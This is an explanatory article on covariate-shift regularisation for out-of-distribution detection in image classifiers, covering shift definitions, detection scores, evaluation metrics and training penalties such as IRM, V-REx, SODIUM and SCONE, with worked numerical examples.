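# Covariate-shift regularisation for out-of-distribution detection

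## Covariate shift, unknown classes and how a detector is tested

Covariate-shift regularisation adds a term to a classifier's training loss that penalises the classifier for reacting to changes in style, noise or setting that do not change the correct class. The name covers a family of such terms, with no single standard loss. Some act on the network's internal features, others on its predictions or its scores for unfamiliar inputs. Most of the founding experiments date from 2023 and 2024. One purpose is to help with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes the classifier knows.

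*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from driving. A classifier learns to recognise road objects from pictures taken in sunshine, and is then shown a car in the snow and a deer, which is not among its labels. It should still classify the car as a car. None of its labels fits the deer, so it should flag that picture and leave the decision to a human or a cautious fallback. But both pictures look unlike the training data, and a network can treat the car in the snow as the more unfamiliar of the two.

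### Two kinds of shift

Write $P(x)$ for the distribution of inputs and $P(y|x)$ for the probability of each label given an input. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define covariate shift by two conditions:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y|x) = P_{\text{test}}(y|x).$$

Snow changes which pictures the classifier receives but not what counts as a car. If the training set held no snowy pictures, $P_{\text{train}}(y|x)$ is undefined for them, so the second condition, that $P(y|x)$ stays the same, has to mean that a human labeller would still use the same rule. The classifier has only an estimate of that rule, made from sunny pictures, and the estimate can be poor in snow even though the rule has not changed.

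Semantic shift occurs when new classes appear. Tamang and colleagues write it as $P_{\text{train}}(y|x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(y|x)$, whether or not $P(x)$ changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) also requires $P(x)$ to stay the same, which is hard to reconcile with the deer example, since pictures of deer are new inputs as well as new labels. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a plainer definition that is easy to build a data set from, namely that the outliers and the training data share no labels.

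The sunny car is an in-distribution (ID) input, the snowy car is a covariate-shifted input, and the deer is a semantic outlier. Classifying the snowy car correctly is OOD generalisation, while flagging the deer is OOD detection. The shared prefix makes the two terms easy to confuse. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, lists confusing terminology among the pitfalls that have held the field back.

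Researchers disagree about whether a detector should also flag inputs like the snowy car. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that existing benchmarks either left such inputs out or counted them as OOD, and objected that the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training distribution. Others think a detector should flag them, and in medicine they have a decent case. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on skin-lesion photographs free of ink marks, rulers and colour charts, then counted photographs with ink or colour charts as OOD. The lesion is still malignant or benign, but these additions degrade the classifier's performance, and they can be detected only from the image because no metadata records them. *Revisiting Logit Distributions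 for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise counts sketches and other altered pictures of known classes as OOD. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for distinguishing between shifts of the same kind because they call for different interventions.

Whether a detector should flag an input with covariate shift depends largely on whether the classifier is still reliable on that input. If the classifier correctly labels a car photographed in snow, a flag is a false alarm. If it is guessing, the flag may be the system's most useful output. A covariate-shift penalty trains the detector to tolerate these shifts, on the assumption that they are usually harmless. To the extent that it works, it also weakens the signal needed by someone who wants to find shifts such as ink marks on an image.

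### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors consist of a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. If higher scores mean stranger inputs, the detector flags every input with $S(x) > \tau$. The threshold can be set without any outliers by choosing the value that accepts 95% of held-out known inputs. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin images, sets its threshold this way, but its score is higher for more familiar images. The score measures how well the main directions of variation in the training images' features can reconstruct a new image's features. The study uses a threshold of 0.9426, which 95% of validation images exceed, to check new image collections for covariate shift.

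The commonest scores come straight from the classifier. For $K$ classes it outputs $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability score is $S(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$, so a classifier that is unsure of every class produces a high score. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed for this job in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is

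$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. The softmax score therefore ignores the overall size of the logits, which is informative because familiar inputs tend to produce larger ones. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two images and a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles). One image came from CIFAR-10 and the other from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), which shares no class with it. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, almost useless for telling the images apart, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

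Other scores measure distance in feature space. The featuriser, the part of the network before the final layer, turns an input into a vector $z$. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, keep two reference points, $c_{\text{in}}$ for inputs that seem known and $c_{\text{out}}$ for inputs that seem to be outliers, and compare the distances:

$$S(x) = \frac{\lVert z - c_{\text{in}} \rVert}{\lVert z - c_{\text{in}} \rVert + \lVert z - c_{\text{out}} \rVert}.$$

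The method subtracts this ratio from 1, so a high score means the input is probably known. An input at distance 2 from the known point and 6 from the outlier point has a ratio of 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25, so it scores 0.75. The method estimates both points from the unlabelled stream of test inputs and updates them with each batch. Older distance scores measure from the training data instead. The Mahalanobis score, for instance, is the distance between a new input and a normal distribution fitted to the training features.

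### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates known inputs from outliers. It is the probability that a random outlier gets a more outlier-like score than a random known input (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*). Suppose the known inputs are two sunny cars with energies of −12 and −11 and a snowy car at −7, and the outliers are two deer at −9 and −8. The deer has the higher energy in four of the six possible car and deer pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

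FPR95 is the percentage of outliers a detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. With 20 known inputs and 20 outliers, that threshold accepts 19 of the known inputs. If it also accepts 6 outliers, the FPR95 is 30%.

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Its meaning depends on which group counts as positive, so figures that follow different conventions are not comparable. Bai and colleagues count known inputs as positive, which gives the definition just used. Hendrycks and colleagues and the OpenOOD benchmark count outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. On the same 40 inputs, catching 19 of the 20 outliers might require a threshold that also flags 5 of the 20 known inputs, which would give an FPR95 of 25%.

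AUROC and FPR95 can also diverge. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six sets of outliers and found that replacing the softmax score with an energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six sets.

### Regularisers that use outliers

A score works on any trained classifier, but one can also train the classifier so that the score works better. The usual objective adds a weighted regulariser $R$ to the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for getting labels right:

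$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda R(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\lambda$ is the regulariser's weight. A covariate-shift penalty can serve as the regulariser. *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses two regularisers together, one to reduce sensitivity to style and one for outliers, each with its own weight.

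The two commonest regularisers for detection have nothing to do with style. Both need a set of auxiliary outliers, pictures of classes that are neither in the training labels nor in the later test. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains the classifier to be as uncertain as possible on them:

$$R_{\text{OE}} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big].$$

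This is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction. With ten classes, it reaches its minimum, $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, when every class gets probability 0.1. A prediction that gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 has a cross-entropy of about 4.15. Hendrycks and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ for images and 1.0 for text. For CIFAR-10, they took the auxiliary outliers from a huge collection of small web images, and ten epochs of fine-tuning raised the average AUROC of the softmax score from 89.3% to 97.8%. They also tried using images distorted with noise as the outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. This was an early hint that training a network to react to a nuisance does little to help it detect new content.

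The energy loss of Liu and colleagues acts on the energy score directly, through two margins:

$$R_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{known}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big].$$

The penalty is zero for a known input with energy below $m_{\text{in}}$ and for an outlier with energy above $m_{\text{out}}$. Otherwise, it is the square of the distance to the margin, hence the name "squared hinge". The best margins for CIFAR-10 were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. (These values come from the paper's appendix; the main text has the two candidate ranges swapped.) With these margins, a known picture with energy −20 has a penalty of $3^2 = 9$, and an outlier with energy −7 has a penalty of $2^2 = 4$. After fine-tuning with this loss, the classifier accepted 3.32%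 of outliers at the 95% threshold, compared with 8.53% after outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, the figures were 47.55% and 58.10%.

What does the energy loss do to a snowy car? *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) derives the energy that minimises the loss, on the assumption that any input could have come from either set:

$$E^*(x) = m_{\text{out}} - p(\text{in}|x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}),$$

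where $p(\text{in}|x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from the known set and not from the outliers. With margins of −23 and −5, an input equally likely to have come from either gets an energy of −14. A snowy car, however, may be vanishingly rare in both sets. Its ideal energy then rests on the ratio of two tiny densities, about which the data offer next to no evidence, and its actual energy depends on how the network extrapolates from cars in the sun. A covariate-shift penalty is an attempt to govern that extrapolation.

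### Three ways to arrange the test

Whether the attempt appears to succeed depends heavily on which inputs go into the test.

The clean test uses ordinary known-class inputs and outliers, but no deliberately shifted known-class inputs. The OpenOOD version for CIFAR-10 compares 9,000 test photographs of the ten classes with outliers from six other data sets, including CIFAR-100, SVHN and close-ups of textures.

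The full-spectrum test of Yang and colleagues keeps the outliers and adds covariate-shifted inputs to the known side. In one of their benchmarks, the classifier learns handwritten digits. The test counts SVHN's photographed house numbers as known because they show the same digits, while the outliers include letters and clothes on the same plain background as the training images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the same house numbers are outliers, so whether a data set is OOD depends on the classes the classifier learned. Another of their benchmarks trains on chest X-rays from a single source and counts X-rays from other sources as known. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same arrangement on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

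In a shared-shift test, known inputs and outliers both come from the same new conditions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues hold out a class and a domain, meaning all the data gathered under one set of conditions. A classifier might learn dogs and elephants from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then be tested on sketches of dogs, elephants and houses. Lee and colleagues instead apply the same 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to both known inputs and outliers. They reason that a self-driving car may well meet an unfamiliar type of vehicle but will hardly ever see a medical scan, and that a change in the weather affects everything in view.

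A made-up detector shows how much the verdicts can differ. It gives three cars in the sun energies of −12, −11 and −10, and two deer in the sun energies of −9 and −8. Snow adds 5 to the energy of anything, and a perfect penalty would remove this effect.

| Test | Energies of known inputs | Energies of outliers | AUROC without penalty | AUROC with perfect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −12, −11, −10 | −9, −8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
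| Full-spectrum | −12, −11, −10, −7, −6, −5 | −9, −8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shared-shift | −7, −6, −5 | −4, −3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty restores the detector's performance in the full-spectrum test but appears useless in the other two. In the shared-shift test, this is misleading because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, and snow shifts them all by the same amount. Without the penalty, a threshold of −9.5 chosen in sunny conditions would still reject every snowy car.

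The outliers in a clean test usually come from a different source than the known inputs, so they differ in style as well as content. Wang, Vaze and Han note this about scene photographs from the Places collection, which are often used as outliers for ImageNet classifiers. Part of a detector's score can come from reacting to style, so a penalty that removes this reaction could lower the score on the clean test while improving detection on snowy images.

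A real shift also doesn't move every score by the same amount. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 86.94% for the softmax score on clean images and 72.81% after corrupting both the known inputs and the outliers. A nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance from a new input to the closest training features, fell from 75.87% to 37.77%. That is well below chance, meaning that corrupted pictures of known classes were more often than not further from the training features than corrupted outliers were. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the same score fell only from 81.16% to 65.35%, so the loss that a penalty would have to reverse varies a great deal from one network and data set to another.

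## How a covariate-shift penalty is written

To control how a network extrapolates from images of cars in the sun to images of cars in the snow, a covariate-shift penalty needs some evidence of how snow changes an image. That evidence may be an altered copy of a training image, labelled data from several domains, or unlabelled inputs the classifier receives in use. Penalties also differ in what they keep constant under the shift. This choice matters more for detection than for classification, because a penalty can keep every class probability constant while the energy score changes.

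### Redrawing an image in another style

The ideal training data would be pairs of photographs of the same car, one in sun and one in snow. Such pairs are rare, so SODIUM, the method of Wang and colleagues, generates them with a network trained beforehand on the training domains. A semantic encoder $E_s$ maps an image to a vector $s$, meant to record what the image depicts, and a style encoder $E_v$ maps it to a vector $v$, meant to record how it looks. A decoder $D$ turns the two vectors back into an image. To make a pair, SODIUM keeps $s$, replaces $v$ with a vector $v'$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and decodes. If the encoders have separated content from style properly, the new image shows the same car in a different style.

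The penalty is the average distance between the features of the two images:

$$R_{\text{DG}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,v'}\,\big\lVert g(x) - g\big(D(E_s(x), v')\big) \big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $g$ is the featuriser, and DG stands for domain generalisation, the task of learning from several domains and working in an unseen one. If the photograph has features (4, 1) and the redrawn copy has features (1, 5), the pair contributes a distance of 5.

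SODIUM's full loss adds this penalty and an outlier term to the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta_1 R_{\text{DG}} + \beta_2 R_{\text{OOD}} .$$

$R_{\text{OOD}}$ is the squared-hinge energy loss described above, but SODIUM generates outliers instead of collecting them. It mixes the semantic vectors of two images from different classes, say a dog and an elephant, and decodes the result in a random style. A mixture that is nearly all dog still belongs to the dog class, so SODIUM fits a normal distribution to the semantic vectors of each class and keeps only mixtures that have low density under every one of these distributions.

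The two penalties also work together. In $R_{\text{OOD}}$, the known images are originals but every outlier comes from the decoder, so a network could lower the loss by learning to detect the decoder's artefacts. $R_{\text{DG}}$ discourages this shortcut by pulling the features of decoded known images towards those of the originals.

In each training step, SODIUM computes the cross-entropy on a batch, redraws every image to get $R_{\text{DG}}$, makes and filters the mixtures to get $R_{\text{OOD}}$, and updates the network. It then adjusts the penalty's weight:

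$$\beta_1 \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \beta_1 + \eta_{\text{dg}}\,(R_{\text{DG}} - \gamma_1)\big\}.$$

The user sets the margin $\gamma_1$, which is how much the features may change, and training finds the weight needed to achieve this. The step size is $\eta_{\text{dg}}$. With a margin of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a batch with $R_{\text{DG}} = 0.5$ raises the weight by 0.02, and a later batch with $R_{\text{DG}} = 0.06$ lowers it by 0.002. The same rule updates $\beta_2$, using a separate margin and step size.

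This rule comes from *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021), whose method, MBDG, uses the same kind of image generator. Robey et al. start by requiring the prediction for an image to be the same in every domain. No one can enforce this exactly on a neural network, so they allow an average discrepancy of up to $\gamma$ and treat the weight as the multiplier of that constraint.

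Robey and colleagues tested the moving weight on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The classifier has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and colour predicts the training label better than shape does. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, which caps the achievable accuracy at 75%. Average accuracy over three test domains was 68.5% with the moving weight and 58.1% with a fixed weight. Nearly all of the gain came from the domain where the link between colour and label reverses, in which the moving weight gave 63.5% and the fixed weight 27.2%. The fixed weight did better in one of the other two domains, with 73.7% against 68.4%. These figures are classification accuracies on shifted inputs, not detection scores. Robey and colleagues also acknowledge that ColoredMNIST is not pure covariate shift, because the relationship between colour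 and label changes between domains.

MBDG compares class probabilities where SODIUM compares features. Its penalty is

$$R_{\text{MBDG}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) \log \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}\Big],$$

where $x'$ is the redrawn copy. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Wang and colleagues argue that features are the better target because they hold more information than a handful of class probabilities, and some outliers differ from known inputs only subtly. For a direct comparison of the two targets they offer a pair of two-dimensional plots, which is thin support.

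Penalising features has a more concrete advantage when the detector uses the energy score. If snow lowers every logit equally, MBDG's penalty stays at zero while the energy rises, as it did for the made-up detector in the full-spectrum test. A zero $R_{\text{DG}}$ rules this out because identical features give identical logits and energy. But a network can also cut $R_{\text{DG}}$ by 90% without changing any logit, by dividing all its features by ten and multiplying the final layer's weights by ten.

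### Agreement across domains

Other penalties need no image generator. They need training data sorted by domain, and they compare the domains with one another.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the oldest of the penalties described here. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) motivates it with a classifier for cows and camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the classifier learns to tell them apart by landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. But the link between cow and grass is unlikely to be equally strong everywhere. It might hold for 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, and this variation would show that the link is unreliable.

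IRM therefore looks for features on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible choice in every domain. Solving that problem directly would mean finding the best classifier for every domain at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a gradient penalty:

$$\min_f \sum_{e} \Big( R_e(f) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot f) \big\rVert^2 \Big).$$

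$R_e(f)$ is the average loss in domain $e$, and $w$ is a dummy number, fixed at 1, that multiplies all the logits. The gradient is zero if scaling the logits up or down slightly would not reduce the loss in that domain. The classifier's confidence therefore has to be right in each domain separately.

In the cow example, suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that the landscape matches the animal in 80% of pictures in the first domain and 90% in the second. A classifier that looks only at the landscape does best on the pooled data with a confidence of 0.85. The pooled gradient is then zero, so ordinary training does not correct it. However, the classifier is overconfident by 0.05 in the first domain and underconfident by 0.05 in the second. At a confidence of 0.85, the two logits differ by about 1.73, so the gradients are about +0.087 and −0.087. Their squares sum to 0.015, which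 is then multiplied by $\lambda$. A classifier that relies on the animal's shape and is equally accurate in both domains can reduce the penalty to zero.

The gradient from a small batch is noisy, and squaring it adds a spurious penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore draw two independent batches from each domain and multiply their gradients, which gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty. The domains must also differ in their correlations, so two random halves of one data set cannot serve as separate domains.

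*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) notes that many later methods build on this penalty. However, a low value is weak evidence of invariance. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes a case in which the penalty was close to zero but IRMv1 had not found an invariant predictor. It also cites a result that, for linear classifiers, the guarantee requires more training domains than spurious correlations. The number of spurious correlations in photographs is unknown.

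V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), is simpler. It penalises the variance of the losses across $m$ domains:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big).$$

Computing the penalty in a training step takes the average loss for each domain and the variance of those averages. With two domains and $\beta = 10$, a classifier with losses of 0.2 and 0.6 has a total loss of 0.8 and a variance of 0.04, so its objective is 1.2. A classifier with a loss of 0.45 in both domains has a lower objective, 0.9, although its total loss is higher and its loss in the easier domain is more than twice as large. The penalty is used because shifts at test time may be larger versions of the differences between training domains. If the loss is flat across those differences, it should change less when they grow.

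V-REx has a drawback when one domain is harder than the other. If snow hides half of each car, some errors are unavoidable in the snow, and V-REx can even out the losses only by making the classifier worse in the sun. IRM handles this case better, because a classifier can have the right level of confidence in both domains and still make more errors in one of them.

Strictly speaking, IRM is hardly a covariate-shift penalty, because it targets correlations that change between domains, such as the one between cows and grass. Under pure covariate shift, $P(y|x)$ is the same in every domain, so a classifier that uses the entire input already satisfies IRM's condition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* concludes that IRM should not be expected to beat ordinary training in that case, but that V-REx can still help because it responds to any difference in loss between domains.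 Neither method protects the energy score, because an equal drop in all the logits changes neither the cross-entropy nor IRM's gradient. MBDG's penalty has the same limitation.

Partial conditional invariant regularisation (PCIR) compares the features themselves. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, designed it for anomaly detection, where the training data contain only normal examples and the detector has to flag everything else. One of their tasks is to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their slides differently. The penalty is

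$$\Omega_{\text{PCIR}} = \sum_{e \neq e'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(Z \mid W = 0, E = e),\; P(Z \mid W = 0, E = e')\big).$$

$Z$ is the feature vector, $E$ is the hospital, and $W = 0$ means that the tissue is normal. MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. Its square can be computed from a similarity function $k$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_1, z_2) + \mathbb{E}\,k(\tilde z_1, \tilde z_2) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_1, \tilde z_1),$$

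with $z_1, z_2$ drawn from $P$ and $\tilde z_1, \tilde z_2$ from $Q$. A common choice is $k(a, b) = e^{-\lVert a - b \rVert^2 / 2}$. If each feature vector is a single number, and all normal images from one hospital have the value 0 and all those from another the value 1, the squared discrepancy is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.607 = 0.787$. A training step needs a batch of normal images from each hospital, and adds the discrepancy for every pair of hospitals to the detector's usual loss.

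The penalty is conditional because it compares normal tissue from one hospital with normal tissue from another. If one hospital sees more tumours than another, the features of their images, taken as a whole, should differ. The penalty is partial because the training data contain no tumours, so the same comparison can't be made for them.

An encoder that maps every image to the same point has no discrepancy, so it minimises PCIR but can't detect anomalies. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the problem with points $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, where normal points have $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3$ records the environment. An encoder that keeps only $x_1$ ignores the environment, but it can't tell the normal point (1, 1, 1) from the anomaly (1, 2, 1). If the encoder keeps all three numbers, its output changes with the environment. An encoder that keeps only $x_1$ and $x_2$ ignores the environment and can still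 tell the two points apart. The penalty alone does not favour this encoder over the one that keeps only $x_1$, so the detector's main loss has to preserve the information needed to detect anomalies.

Matching whole distributions can also be the wrong goal. If one hospital treats older patients, its healthy tissue may look different, and the penalty pushes the encoder to erase that difference. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this objection to feature matching in general. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) shows that a weaker condition is enough in an idealised setting with unlimited training data. The features must allow good predictions and cover the same range of values in every domain, but how often each value occurs may differ between domains.

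Nuisance-aware detection starts from a nuisance that someone has recorded for each training image, such as whether the background is grass or sand. It uses a method called nuisance-randomised distillation (NURD), which first breaks the link between the nuisance $z$ and the label $y$ by giving each example the weight $p(y)/p(y|z)$. If 90% of the pictures with grass show cows and the two animals are equally common overall, a cow on grass gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and a camel on grass gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. After weighting, grass says nothing about the animal. With $r(x)$ for the features and $p_{\perp}$ for the reweighted data, the training objective is

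$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{p_\perp}\big[-\log p(y \mid r(x))\big] + \lambda\, I_{p_\perp}\big([r(x), y];\, z\big).$$

$I$ is mutual information, which is zero only if the features and label together are independent of the nuisance. Including the label rules out features that are independent of the nuisance overall but still depend on it within each class. To estimate the mutual information, a second network learns to distinguish real combinations of features, label and nuisance from combinations in which the nuisance has been shuffled. If it can do no better than guess, the penalty is zero. The weights can only work if the training set contains some exceptions to the usual pairing of label and nuisance, such as camels on grass.

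### Energy margins on unlabelled data

A classifier in use receives a stream of unlabelled inputs, and some of them show the very shifts and unknown classes that its makers would have liked to train on. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, proposed a way to learn from such a stream, which they call WOODS. They assume that it mixes ID inputs with outliers:

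$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}.$$

WOODS trains the detector to reject as much of the unlabelled data as it can, subject to two constraints. The detector may reject at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled ID inputs, and the classifier must stay accurate.

This can work even when most of the unlabelled data is ID. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled images, of which 900 are ID and 100 are outliers, and $\alpha = 0.05$. The labelled ID images come from the same distribution as the 900, so a detector that meets the constraint can reject only about 45 of them. It can reject more images only by finding the outliers. At best, it rejects all 100 outliers and accepts about 855 images, all of them ID.

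Bai and colleagues add covariate-shifted inputs to the mixture. In their main setting, 1,000 unlabelled images would include about 400 ID images, 500 noisy images of known classes and 100 outliers. The constraint protects only the ID images. Rejecting the noisy images improves the WOODS objective, so training pushes their energies up along with those of the outliers. This also tends to flatten the class probabilities, which lowers accuracy on the noisy images.

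Their method, SCONE, changes one number. For unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_i$ and labelled ID inputs $x_j$, it solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_\theta \;& \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{E(\tilde x_i) \le 0\} \\
\text{subject to}\;& \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{E(x_j) \ge \eta\} \le \alpha, \\
& \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\hat y(x_j) \ne y_j\} \le \tau .
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The first line counts the unlabelled inputs that the detector accepts, with the boundary at zero energy. The second requires nearly all ID inputs to have energy below the negative margin $\eta$. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the WOODS problem. With $\eta = -10$, an ID image at energy −3 is on the correct side of the boundary but violates the margin.

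No term in SCONE compares a shifted input with an unshifted one, so the method affects covariate-shifted inputs only indirectly. If a snowy car has features close to those of some sunny car, and the network's outputs do not change abruptly between the two, then lowering the sunny car's score to −10 also lowers the snowy car's. But the first line of the objective still raises the snowy car's score. Bai and colleagues expect the lowering effect to be stronger because the margin is a hard constraint. If the snowy car's features are far from those of every sunny car, only the raising effect applies.

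A count has no useful gradient, so both methods replace it with a smooth curve. The loss for an unlabelled input becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,w E(\tilde x)}},$$

where $w$ is a learned slope. (The WOODS paper prints the opposite sign, which comes to the same thing if the learned $w$ is negative.) The curve helps to explain why a large margin protects shifted inputs. With $w = 1$, the upward push on an unlabelled input is 0.25 at zero energy but only about 0.00005 at −10. Once a snowy car has followed its sunny neighbours down that far, the objective almost stops acting on it.

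The constraints enter the loss through the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. If $u$ is the amount by which a constraint is exceeded, the method adds

$$\psi_\beta(u, \lambda) = \begin{cases} \lambda u + \tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2 & \text{if } \beta u + \lambda \ge 0, \\[2pt] -\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2\beta} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each constraint has its own $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Each training step updates the network on one batch of labelled ID inputs and one of unlabelled inputs. At the end of each epoch, the method raises $\lambda$ in proportion to any excess over the constraint's limit. If the excess is larger than a tolerance, it also multiplies $\beta$ by a factor such as 1.5. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a tolerance of 0.05, a smoothed false-alarm rate of 0.15 is an excess of 0.10, so both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ increase.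 The classification constraint uses cross-entropy in place of the error rate, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues set its limit at twice the loss of the classifier they started from.

This is the same idea as SODIUM's moving weight, but with more settings to choose. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which applies WOODS to photographs of plants, lists the additional dual variables, penalty weights and tolerances. It also calls WOODS's data assumption the most realistic of any method it tests. However, its own wild data were assembled from unlabelled plant photographs and a standard collection of outliers. The two earlier papers also built their mixtures from benchmark data sets. The proportions in all three papers were therefore known, which they would not be in a real stream.

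### Contrastive consistency

The last approach makes an input's features resemble those of its perturbed copy more than those of other inputs. Full-spectrum contrastive denoising (FSCD, 2025) belongs to this family. In its standard form the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,z \cdot z^{+}}}{e^{\,z \cdot z^{+}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,z \cdot z_i^{-}}},$$

where $z$ is the feature vector of the input, $z^+$ that of its perturbed copy, and $z_1^-, \dots, z_n^-$ those of other inputs in the batch. The dot product measures similarity. If the copy has a similarity of 3 and two other images have similarities of 1 and 0, the loss is about 0.17. If noise reduces the copy's similarity to 1, the loss rises to 0.86.

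Unlike a plain distance, this loss does not reward the network for mapping every input to one point. With two other images in the batch, identical features would give a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, higher than in either case above. However, the basic version pushes different images apart even when they show the same kind of object, such as two cars in one batch. Versions that use labels can treat images of the same class as matches.

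Much depends on the perturbation. Rotating a sketch or changing its colours produces another sketch, so consistency between the two says little about photographs. Ruan and colleagues therefore prefer to pair an image with a text description, since a photograph and a sketch of a dog may have much the same caption. They also add a second term for data from several domains:

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{x' \text{ from other domains}} e^{\,z \cdot z(x')}}{\sum_{\text{all } x''} e^{\,z \cdot z(x'')}} .$$

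This penalty falls as more of the images with similar features come from other domains. It has the same role as PCIR but acts on similarity rather than distributions. Ruan and colleagues designed it for classification, not for detecting unknown classes.

### When the shifts are the wrong ones

Each of these methods relies on a sample of shifts, which can be too narrow. MBDG's results show how much this matters. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, Robey and colleagues raised accuracy from 73.3% with ordinary training to 94.8%. They credit the generator's ability to vary colour and brightness, and accuracy was lower when they replaced the generator with standard changes to brightness, contrast and colour. The full method improved accuracy on aerial photographs only from 51.3% to 52.3%, and when paintings were the unseen domain, it did worse than ordinary training, with 80.6% against 83.2%.

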